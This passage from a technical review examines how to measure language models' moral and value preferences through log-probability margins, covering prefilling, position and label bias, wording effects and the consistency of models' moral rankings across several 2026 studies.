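The effect of prefilling varied by model and test. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave a valid label on 10.7 percent of MMLU questions without prefilling and on only 41.2 percent with it. On a test of social reasoning, Mistral-Nemo's rate of valid labels fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.9 percent. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 93.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 77.5 to 64.3 percent for Gemma 7B. Researchers therefore still need to check how much probability the model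 assigns to the listed options after prefilling.

Prefilling also changes what the margin measures. It skips the point at which the model might have refused or objected to both options, so the margin describes what the model would choose once it had started to answer. If an intervention mainly makes the model more willing to refuse, a prefilled margin may not change at all. The wording of the opening can also affect the margin, since "The correct option is" implies, unlike "my answer is", that a moral dilemma has a right answer. A researcher should use the same opening before and after the intervention, and measure refusals separately without prefilling.

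### Comparing three ways to measure values

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with correct answers. Shen and colleagues compared three scores on value questions, using 206 items from the World Values Survey and models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The token score applied softmax to the logits of the labels. The sequence score used the perplexity of the label and option together, for example "A. Strongly agree":

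$$p_i=\frac{1/\mathrm{ppl}_i}{\sum_j 1/\mathrm{ppl}_j}$$

The text score was the share of ten sampled replies that chose each option.

The researchers varied the format in ways that should not affect anyone's values. They used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, a prefilled opening, and an example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels and replaced the letters with numbers. For each variation, they recorded how often the top answer changed and how far the whole distribution moved.

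These changes affected all three scores. The sequence score was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Sampled text was not consistently more stable than token probabilities when the prompt style changed, but in the Llama and Qwen models it was less affected by labels and their order. Models that were unstable under one kind of change tended to be unstable under the other, and for the token score, the correlation between the two rates of changed answers was 0.90.

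Some of the sequence score's advantage may come from averaging over tokens. Once the model has written "A.", it can copy the rest of the option from the prompt, so the remaining tokens are often almost certain. If the letters differ by 4 nats and each option has four tokens, averaging reduces the difference to about 1 nat. This flattens the distribution, which leaves less room for it to change. Averaging can't explain why the top answer also changed less often in several models. But a margin from a sequence score will usually be smaller than one from a label, so the two are not directly comparable.

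Shen and colleagues note that a score that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless, so they ran two further tests. In the first, they told the model which of six countries its persona came from and checked whether its answers moved closer to those of people there. Token scores improved the most in the majority of models, while sampled text barely changed in several, including Llama 3.1 70B.

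The second test compared the value scores with the actions that models favoured. GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios for each value question, each with two actions reflecting opposing values. For instance, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a care home nearby. The models rated how much they favoured each action. In most cases, these ratings correlated only weakly with the value scores, at 0.1 to 0.3. Sampled text reached about 0.4 in two Qwen models, but no method did consistently well. The ratings are answers to questions, so the test does not show what a model would do when acting on its own. The results do suggest that switching from labels to perplexity or sampled text will not by itself make a value score predict much else.

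### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first token of their output may reveal little about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forces models to begin their solutions to mathematics problems with unlikely tokens and measures how often they still reach the correct answer. The post-trained version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, but its accuracy was almost the same with any of the top 20. The base version's accuracy fell from 70 percent with the most likely token to 55 percent with the twentieth.

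A researcher could instead read the margin after the reasoning, just before the final letter. By then the text has often settled on an answer, so the margin mostly measures how clearly the model stated its conclusion. The uncertainty lies in which chain of reasoning it happened to write. If $r$ stands for a chain, the overall probability of A is an average over chains:

$$P(A)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(A\mid r)$$

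The researcher can estimate the overall margin by sampling many chains of thought, averaging the probabilities of A and of B across them, and then subtracting the logarithm of B's average from that of A's. Averaging the margins themselves can give the wrong sign. If nine chains in ten end with a margin of 2 nats for A and the tenth ends with 20 nats for B, the average margin is −0.2 nats, which favours B. But the model would choose A about 79 percent of the time, so the correct overall margin is 1.34 nats in favour of A.

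Montero-Porras and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off reasoning in their GPT models. This gives a clean margin, but only for answers the models give without reasoning. Steering or training might change which considerations a model raises while reasoning, and this margin would miss that change.

### What commercial interfaces reveal

A researcher can read every logit of an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to a model reveal much less. Montero-Porras and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from four GPT models and three open-weight ones, but had to leave out Claude and Gemini. For the models they included, they used only the five most likely tokens at each position.

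The API may reject requests for log probabilities from OpenAI's reasoning models. A user in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although others in the thread got them from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Prefilling has also become harder. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent software, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it.

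A short list of tokens is a problem for margins because the less likely option may not be on it. Jian and colleagues requested the top 20 tokens and filled such gaps with the probability not assigned to any token on the list. They split this leftover probability equally among the missing options and capped each share at the lowest probability of any option on the list. Suppose A has a probability of 0.97, B is missing and 0.001 is left over. B then gets 0.001, and the margin is 6.9 nats. The true probability of B could be far lower, so 6.9 is a minimum. If the leftover probability later doubles, the estimated margin falls by 0.7 nats even if B has not changed. When no option appeared on the list, Jian and colleagues gave all options equal probability. A model that refused to answer would then have a margin of zero, as if it were undecided. These choices matter little for estimating the distribution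 of survey answers, but they make the method unsuitable for measuring small margin shifts.

If an interface doesn't return probabilities, the researcher has to sample complete answers and count them. This works for models that reason and also records refusals, but it is imprecise. If 75 of 100 valid answers are A, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.23 nats. If only one is A, the standard error is about 1 nat, nearly as large as the shift in the sports-club example.

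## Effects of option order, answer labels and wording

Even a correctly calculated margin depends on how the researcher presents the question. A model may favour the first option, the letter A, or the word "no", regardless of what the answers mean. This bias cancels out of the margin shift if it is equally strong before and after the intervention. If the intervention changes the bias, the margin shifts even when the model's preference between the two values stays the same.

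### A simple model of order bias

Suppose a model's preference for the target answer is worth $v$ nats, and whichever option comes first gains $b$ nats. The target's margin is $m_1=v+b$ when it comes first and $m_2=v-b$ when it comes second, so

$$v=\frac{m_1+m_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{m_1-m_2}{2}$$

With $v=0.4$ and $b=1.5$, the margin is 1.9 when the target is listed first and −1.1 when it is listed second. The model picks the first option both times, so its choices alone don't show a preference for the target. Averaging the two margins, which is called swap averaging, gives 0.4, a slight preference for the target. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits the same equation to models that compare chatbot replies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) applies the correction directly to logits when models choose between investment portfolios.

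Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging margins. In the example, the target's share of the two answers is 0.87 in one order and 0.25 in the other, with a mean of 0.56. If an intervention removed the bias and left $v$ unchanged, the mean probability would rise to 0.60, as if the model had come to favour the target more, while the mean margin would stay at 0.4.

Option order also distorts measures that count choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines tests of whether models favour text they wrote themselves. When Llama 3.1 70B judged pairs of product descriptions in both orders, order decided its choice on 72 percent of the items that contained its own text but only 26 percent of the others. Each item decided by order gives both sides one win, which pulls the share of wins towards one half. The raw share of wins was therefore 0.195 lower for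 Llama's own text than for other models' text. This difference almost disappeared among items where Llama chose the same description in both orders.

### Where the correction fails

Swap averaging assumes that coming first helps both options equally. Suppose it favors the target by 1.5 nats but the alternative by only 0.5. With $v=0.4$, the margins are 1.9 and −0.1, and their mean is 0.9, more than twice the true preference. Some preference $v$ and order effect $b$ will fit any two margins exactly, so asking in both orders can't reveal this error.

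Order bias varies with content. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used the decision model Jev to compare pairs of statements from political science studies. In one study, the model favoured the second statement by 0.036 on the probability scale, and in another it had almost no bias (0.003). A researcher therefore can't measure the bias on one set of questions and subtract it from the results on another. Swapping the option order within each item corrects for differences in bias between items, but not for a bias that favours one option of a pair more than the other.

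Identical options provide a separate check, because any margin between them must come from the layout. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models pairs of identical portfolios and scored them on an index where 1 means equal probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.836 and Qwen 3 14B averaged 0.001, which correspond to gaps of about 0.3 and 7.6 nats. Buchanan and Foster report that position affected choices only when the portfolios were identical or nearly so. If that is right, Qwen's bias can't be a constant 7.6 nats, because a bias that large would also override strong preferences between different portfolios. A test with identical options may therefore overstate the bias on real moral pairs.

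Counting choices can miss position bias when the model strongly favors one answer. If $v=6$ and $b=1.5$, the target's probability is 0.999 in one order and 0.989 in the other, so a hundred sampled answers will look nearly the same in both. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that position bias in four commercial models was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. Interfaces that return only the most likely tokens can also understate large margins. If an interface caps margins at 6.9 nats, true margins of 8 and 4 in the two orders average to 5.45 instead of 6. An intervention that only removed the bias would then appear to raise the preference by 0.55 nats.

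With more than two options, researchers can rotate the list so that every option occupies every position once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *AnyJev Technical Report* that averaging log-probabilities over all rotations removes position bias exactly, provided each logit is the sum of a term for the option and a term for the position. They tested 11 models on two classification tasks with 20 options. Reversing the list changed 33 percent of the answers before averaging, and 14 percent on one task and 18 percent on the other after averaging. If the logits were sums of this kind, reversal would then change no answers, so something else also affects them, perhaps which options are next to each other.

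On a task with two options, averaging cut the changes from 18 percent to zero. This result was guaranteed because both listings produce the same two prompts, so it is not evidence that the additive model holds for pairs. Pairs still seem safer than one long list of all the foundations, because *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that order changed answers more often as the number of options and the model's uncertainty grew.

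### When the intervention changes the bias

Suppose an intervention leaves $v$ at 0.4 but reduces $b$ from 1.5 to 0.4.

| | Target first | Target second | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before | 1.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Margin after | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Margin shift | −1.1 | +1.1 | 0 |

Loyalty would appear to rise by 1.1 nats if the loyal option always came second, and to fall by the same amount if it always came first. Randomizing the order across items reduces this bias on average, but only if the target option comes first in about half of them.

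Existing tests do not always meet this condition. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, wrote 224 scenarios about cultural values, each with two defensible actions. They could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 rows of the published file, and it was the second option in 129. If the change in the table affected all 141 rows, the average margin would rise by about 0.9 nats with no change in values. The researchers kept one order throughout their main run because a pilot had found no substantial order effects, but they did not record the pilot's size or which models it covered. The ranking of 20 models stayed fairly stable across topics and roles, as did the ranking of the 11 models also tested in Russian and at a second temperature. Since the option order never changed, some of this stability could come from each model's fixed preference for one position.

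Fine-tuning can change how strongly a model favours later answer options. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked versions of Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They reversed the answer scale in half the samples and converted all answers to a common scale from 0 to 1. On average, the mean answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, with later options favoured. For versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from different groups, the difference ranged from 0.13 to 0.30.

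Results from a single option order can be misleading. In the original order, the "Middle Eastern" version had a higher mean answer than the "conservative" version (0.52 against 0.45), but in the reversed order it had a lower one (0.25 against 0.32). Averaged over both orders, the two are equal at 0.385. Williams and colleagues attribute the order effect mainly to the shared base model and see no systematic difference between steering methods. But even an unsystematic difference in order bias would distort a comparison of two versions that uses only one order.

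Researchers often report a flip rate, the share of items on which the choice changes when the options swap places. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model by rewarding its own moral arguments, and the flip rate on highly ambiguous dilemmas fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. In the additive model, a choice flips only when the bias $b$ is larger in magnitude than the preference $v$, so the flip rate can fall because $b$ shrinks or because $v$ moves away from zero. Reporting the average size of $b$ before and after the intervention would distinguish these explanations.

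Factual questions about the same options are a useful control. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) proposes a test in which a community group must choose between a promised workshop for four people and a different one for seven. The researcher presents the options in both orders and each time asks which the group should choose, which keeps the promise and which serves more people. If training has changed only the model's priorities, the recommendation will shift to the larger workshop in both orders, and the factual answers will stay correct. If the factual answers also change, training has probably affected how the model uses the answer letters.

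### Answer labels and positions

In the usual layout, option A is also the first option, so $b$ combines a bias towards a label with a bias towards a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over documents, the system answered D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. Moving the answer texts between slots and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84 to 92 percent. The vote reduced the bias, but D was always the last option, so the result does not show whether the bias came from the label or the position.

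Let $p$ be the bias towards the first row and $l$ the bias towards the letter A. To separate the two, the researcher has to vary the row order and the labels independently.

| First row | Second row | Target's margin |
|---|---|---|
| A. Target | B. Alternative | $m_1=v+p+l$ |
| A. Alternative | B. Target | $m_2=v-p-l$ |
| B. Target | A. Alternative | $m_3=v+p-l$ |
| B. Alternative | A. Target | $m_4=v-p+l$ |

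The mean of all four margins is $v$, and the biases are

$$p=\frac{m_1-m_2+m_3-m_4}{4},\qquad l=\frac{m_1-m_2-m_3+m_4}{4}$$

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses this design, with the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2". The mean of the first two margins is already $v$, so researchers who only want to remove the biases can use those two versions. The other two versions help explain what an intervention did, for example whether a steering vector pushed the model towards a letter.

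Most of the evidence that labels matter more than order comes from older models. Didenko and colleagues review work by Zheng and colleagues in which moving the labels to different rows made little difference, but removing them cut one measure of GPT-3.5's bias from 5.5 to 1.0. The direction of the bias depends on the model. On 1,000 questions with evenly distributed correct answers, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D only 15.8 percent, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often. Other studies in the review report a bias towards A that persists when the options are randomly ordered, and a bias towards later options.

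In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku with the answer labels removed, with the options shuffled, and with both changes. Shuffling evened out the model's choices more than removing labels did, and doing both evened them out the most. But doing both reduced accuracy from 67.6 to 23.8 percent, roughly the level of guessing among four options, so the more even choices may only reflect guessing.

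A less drastic approach is to give every option the same kind of uninformative label and ask the model to repeat the answer itself. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did this in *ABCD* and used a sentence-similarity model to match each reply to an option. The variance in accuracy across orders fell to about a third, with little loss of accuracy. However, this method leaves no answer letter whose probability a researcher could read, so a margin would have to come from the text of the options, which introduces problems with length and synonyms.

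### How large the bias is in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions for models without extended reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Told to think step by step |
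|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and that models with extended reasoning are almost unbiased. But margins usually come from direct answers, and larger models are not reliably less biased when they answer directly. The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters has a larger gap than the one with 8 billion. The gap also depends on the language. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when told to think step by step. The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so these figures combine label and position bias.

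MMLU questions also have correct answers, which a capable model may favour strongly enough to outweigh its bias. Moral pairs matched for severity have no correct answer to offset the bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order and label effects on a set of moral questions, but the order effect reached 23.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini in a yes/no format.

### Yes/no questions and agreement

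People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two answers, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid.

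In English, all five models were less likely to agree when a neutrally worded choice was rephrased as a yes/no question. On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second answer 1,265 times under the neutral wording and the equivalent "no" 2,145 times under the yes/no wording. Results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" itself, partly because four of the five also gave many "no" answers to "Do you disagree?".

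The counts do not fit this explanation well. In the "disagree" version, "no" stands for the first answer. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, but it had chosen the first answer 2,129 times under the neutral wording. The other four models also said "no" less often than they had chosen the first answer under the neutral wording. It seems more likely that the models became more willing to reject the statement, or that they had chosen the first answer more often in the neutral version because of its position.

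On questionnaires, by contrast, models that rated a statement highly tended to rate its opposite highly too, according to a study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues that Didenko and colleagues cite. The two ratings correlated at +0.61 to +0.81 in models, whereas in people they correlated negatively, as they should, at −0.69 to −0.82.

A researcher can cancel a constant bias towards either answer word by asking both a question and its reverse. Let $c$ be the bias towards "yes" and $v$ the yes-minus-no margin on the first question without that bias. "Should you keep quiet to protect your clubmate?" then has a margin of $v+c$, and "Should you tell the police?" has a margin of $-v+c$. Half the difference between the two margins is $v$. This assumes that the questions are exact opposites, which is easier to arrange for a pair of actions than for two moral principles.

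### Paraphrases and framing

*Measuring the Machine* gives examples from 2022 of early models changing their answers when a question asked how "unimportant" something was instead of how "important". Results on more recent moral tests still change with small additions to the text. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added one sentence meant to push the model towards one option or the other. Choice rates moved by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three benchmarks, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 points when the researchers repeated the unaltered test. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant text shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percent on average in highly ambiguous scenarios.

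A researcher should keep the wording identical before and after an intervention, then repeat the comparison with several paraphrases. If the loyalty margin rises by 1.1 nats in one wording and falls in two others, the average is weak evidence of a general change in loyalty. A paraphrase can also change what the item measures. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which returning to the original survey wording reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of the least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95.

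For pairs of violations, the researcher must also decide whether to ask which act is worse or which is better. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two situations is "morally worse" and presents each pair in both orders. No study appears to compare the two wordings directly in moral questions, although *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites evidence that emphasising positive or negative outcomes changes the decisions of both people and models.

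Asking both which act is worse and which is better could separate a change in values from a change in attention. Suppose steering makes the model more likely to pick any option about loyalty. It will then pick the betrayal more often in answer to both questions, which looks like greater concern for loyalty when the question is "worse" and less concern when it is "better". A real increase in concern for loyalty should make the model pick the betrayal more often for "worse" and less often for "better".

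### Adding or removing an unpopular option

Deleting option C from the prompt can also change the margin between A and B, even if the model almost never chooses C, because it changes the model's input, which may change the logits of A and B. Keeping C in the prompt but leaving it out of the calculation has no effect on the margin.

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the odds between two portfolios change when a third is added that has a lower return and a higher risk than either. After correcting for position, they scored how stable the odds between the original two were, with 1 meaning no change. The scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to shifts of about 0.2 and 2.7 nats. Models ranked the portfolios fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on which portfolios were offered.

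These were financial choices, and the effect on moral choices may differ in size, but 2.7 nats is more than twice the shift in the sports-club example. A researcher who offers "about the same" or "neither" as a third answer before an intervention needs to offer it afterwards too, even if the model never chooses it. Margins from studies with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

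### The cost of each correction

The corrections multiply the number of calls to the model.

| Correction | Calls per item |
|---|---|
| Two options in both orders | 2 |
| Row order and labels varied separately | 4 |
| Both orders in three paraphrases | 6 |
| "Worse" and "better", each in both orders | 4 |
| Six options, all rotations | 6 |
| Six options, all possible orders | 720 |

A study of 100 pairs with four layouts and three paraphrases needs 1,200 calls before the intervention and 1,200 after it. If a commercial interface returns only text and the researcher samples 100 answers per prompt, the total is 240,000 calls.

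When the budget is limited, swapping the order of the options usually gives more information than repeating the question in the same order. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 as a judge in which its judgments agreed with people's 62.5 percent of the time with three samples in each order, compared with 60.9 percent with six samples in one order at the same cost.

Cai and colleagues show that a researcher may not need to test every pair in both orders. Suppose the model compares a harmful act with a betrayal, the betrayal with a degrading act, and the degrading act with the harmful one, with each pair presented in that order. If each act has a fixed severity, the severities cancel and the three first-minus-second margins add up to $3b$, where $b$ is the position bias. The researcher then needs three calls instead of six. But the method assumes that the bias is the same for all three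 pairs and that the model ranks the acts consistently, and neither is certain for moral choices.

For longer lists, Zhang and colleagues save model calls by stopping the rotation of options once one is far enough ahead. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B needed an average of 10.6 rotations out of 18, and they bounded the rate of changed decisions at 0.8 percent. This bound covers only the final choice, so the margin may still be inaccurate when the rotations stop. To measure a margin shift, a researcher should use the same complete set of layouts before and after the intervention.

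## Whether the choices form a consistent and reliable scale

A margin describes one pair of options. A foundation score, such as the average of all the margins that involve care, assumes that the separate choices fit together. If care, fairness and loyalty each have a fixed strength for the model, and every margin is the difference between two strengths, the margins must add up:

$$m_{\text{care, loyalty}}=m_{\text{care, fairness}}+m_{\text{fairness, loyalty}}$$

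A model that favours care over fairness by 1 nat, and fairness over loyalty by 1 nat, should favour care over loyalty by 2 nats. Transitivity is a weaker condition that concerns only the direction of the choices. If the model favours care over fairness and fairness over loyalty, it should favour care over loyalty by some amount.

Suppose instead that the model favours loyalty over care by 1 nat. The three choices now form a cycle, which no set of strengths can reproduce. A researcher can still calculate foundation scores, but all three are zero because each foundation wins one comparison by 1 nat and loses another by 1 nat. These scores make the model look indifferent, although it picks the same option about 73 percent of the time in every pair. If an intervention then reverses only the choice between loyalty and care, the scores become 1 for care, 0 for fairness and −1 for loyalty. This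 looks like a shift from indifference to a clear ranking, but only one of the three choices has changed.

The shift in a single pair's margin doesn't depend on a common scale, but any statement about "the model's loyalty score" does.

### A test of moral rankings

Wasson, Song and colleagues tested for such a scale in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They used seven moral principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, and care for people's bodies and for their feelings. For each principle, they took six of the Moral Foundations Vignettes and placed one in each of six blocks, ordered from most to least severe in human ratings. Each block therefore had seven acts, which make 21 pairs. The researchers asked the models to pick the morally worse act in each pair by answering "1" or "2", and presented every pair in both orders.

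The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The researchers read the first-token probabilities of the two labels and rescaled them to sum to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the two labels together had at least 98 percent of the probability on average in every model. Five models, six blocks and two orders made 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers compared each set with three standards.

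| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | One order of the seven principles, which every choice follows with a probability of at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive ranking | The same, with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | Probabilities that could arise if the model drew a complete ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

A mixture does not need an overall winner, but it limits how far the probabilities can disagree. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of judging $x$ worse than $y$, every mixture satisfies

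$$P_{xz}\ge P_{xy}+P_{yz}-1$$

because any ranking with $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also has $x$ above $z$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 therefore require at least 0.8 for the third pair. A set with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 has a weak ranking but fits no mixture. In the other direction, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 form a cycle, yet a mixture of rankings can produce them.

Sixty percent of the sets had a weak ranking, far more than expected by chance. Of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices, only 5,040, or 0.24 percent, follow a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and it accounted for most of the decisive rankings. DeepSeek had a weak ranking in nine sets but no decisive rankings.

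But a model can pass these tests without weighing any values. Suppose the researcher always lists care before fairness, and both before loyalty. A model that always picks the first option will then produce a perfectly transitive ranking of care, fairness and loyalty, in that order. If the researcher reverses every pair, the same model will produce the opposite ranking, which is also perfectly transitive.

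Something close to this happened in the experiment. In the most severe block, Grok ranked the liberty violation worst and the loyalty violation least bad. With every pair reversed, those two swapped places, and the five principles in between also reversed their order, except for two neighbours that stayed in their original order. The second ranking was one of the eight decisive ones.

Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In two of the other four, GPT-5.2 gave the same complete ranking in both orders. In the remaining two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each repeated the same cycle between authority, care for feelings and loyalty.

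Choices about money were more consistent in Buchanan and Foster's experiments. Portfolios differ in a few numerical attributes that a model can compare directly, which may be why they are easier to rank than acts such as betrayal and desecration.

### What averaging removes and what it creates

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles across all blocks and both orders. After this averaging, four of the five models had a weak ranking and also fitted a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

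This can happen because the average of several mixtures is always another mixture, while the average of sets that are not mixtures may become one. Averaging can therefore create this kind of structure but never destroy it. With weak rankings it can do either. The researchers give an example with two sets of choices among $x$, $y$ and $z$:

| | $x$ over $y$ | $y$ over $z$ | $x$ over $z$ | Result |
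|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking: $x$, $y$, $z$ |
| Set 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking: $y$, $z$, $x$ |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact and write that it matched none of the separate blocks. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's detailed results show that GPT-5.2's fourth block matched its averaged ranking in both orders. An exact match is also a strict test, since there are 5,040 possible rankings. A pupil's average rank over six exams can be informative even if it differs from the rank in every exam. Some variation between blocks is normal because each block ranks seven particular acts, and for the people in Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment, severity depended more on the act than on its foundation.

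Another weakness of the averaged ranking is that the acts differed in severity. People rated the physical harm as more wrong than the disloyalty in every block (3.2 against 2.0 in the third, for example), so the models may have put care first and loyalty last because the harm was more severe, regardless of how they view the two foundations.

Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and blocks together, so they did not test the effect of swap averaging alone, although their results seem to count against it. Swap averaging combines the two orders within a single pair, which removes a constant position bias but would leave any cycle in the underlying preferences. Averaging over blocks instead combines choices about different acts.

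Averaging over both orders leaves some position bias in the margin if coming first helps one option more than the other. Even in a model with no preferences, the bias left over in 21 pairs could form a ranking. A ranking deserves little trust if its averaged margins are much smaller than the position bias that averaging was meant to correct.

It is safer to average the two orders within each pair, look for cycles within each block, and only then average over blocks. The researcher can report how many blocks agree with the overall direction of each pair. A care score is more reliable when five of six blocks agree with its direction than when the same score comes from three large positive margins and three small negative ones.

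### Noise or several orderings

Inconsistent choices could be random errors around one ranking, or they could come from several rankings, each consistent in itself, that the model uses at different times. Sampling error can't explain the cycles in Wasson and colleagues' experiment, because its probabilities involved no sampling. Two other experiments from 2026 examine these two explanations more directly.

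Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements about the world. Each ladder varies one property, such as the severity of a recession, from least to most desirable. The researchers compared every statement with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, ten times in each order. A model that prefers milder recessions should choose each statement on that ladder at least as often as the one below it, whichever fixed statement they are compared with.

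Models identified the better of two statements from the same ladder with an average accuracy of 97.3 percent. When a ladder's statements were compared with an outside statement, however, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step curves never fell. GPT-5.4 without reasoning had an accuracy of 99.0 percent within ladders, but only 41.3 percent of its curves never fell. With reasoning, that share rose to 58.6 percent. Reasoning also raised the share for the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, but lowered it for GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

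The test is strict, because a single drop from 0.50 to 0.48 fails the whole curve. On average, the closest non-falling curve explained 93 percent of the variation, so most failures were local dips in a rising trend. However, a flat curve passes, so a model that always answered "A" would choose the ladder's statement exactly half the time at every step and score 100 percent. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent with reasoning, but its curves were notably flat.

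Random error does not explain the dips well. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token, and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. A model that reliably chooses the fifth step over some alternative and reliably rejects the sixth is not choosing at random. Failures were also more common on some topics than others. When models answered without reasoning, 38 percent of curves passed for personal freedom and 68 percent for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The evidence for differences between topics is thin, because these two topics had only three and four ladders, and religion, another weak topic, had one.

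The ladder test would be useful for moral forced choices too. A researcher could write mild, moderate and serious versions of the same betrayal and pair each with the same act of cruelty. If the margin for the betrayal doesn't grow as the betrayal gets more serious, a later shift in that margin is hard to interpret as a change in how much loyalty counts in the model's choices.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four areas: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels.

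The researchers first tested the hypothesis that each model has one ranking and makes independent random errors. If so, a model that picks A over B with a probability of 0.7 and B over C with a probability of 0.8 should pick A over C with a probability of at least 0.8. GPT-OSS 20B violated this rule badly. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers rejected the hypothesis for nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained significant when they kept the wording and order fixed.

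They then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five rankings, each with its own random error. This model usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. The estimated number of rankings for the Moral Machine ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. The largest estimates are doubtful because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

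Chawla and colleagues interpret the moral rankings as distinct systems of value, but the statistical pattern alone can't distinguish plural values from what they call structured confusion. Several rankings also appeared on questions of fact, where they can't reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

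In Wasson and colleagues' moral-principles test, 47 of the 60 sets fell outside a class of mixtures that includes every mixture Chawla and colleagues' method can fit. No number of rankings could reproduce those sets exactly. The two findings are compatible, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still be wrong. Together they suggest that the inconsistencies are systematic and depend on the options, order and wording. Some models may have stable alternative rankings, but so far these are a useful statistical description without independent support.

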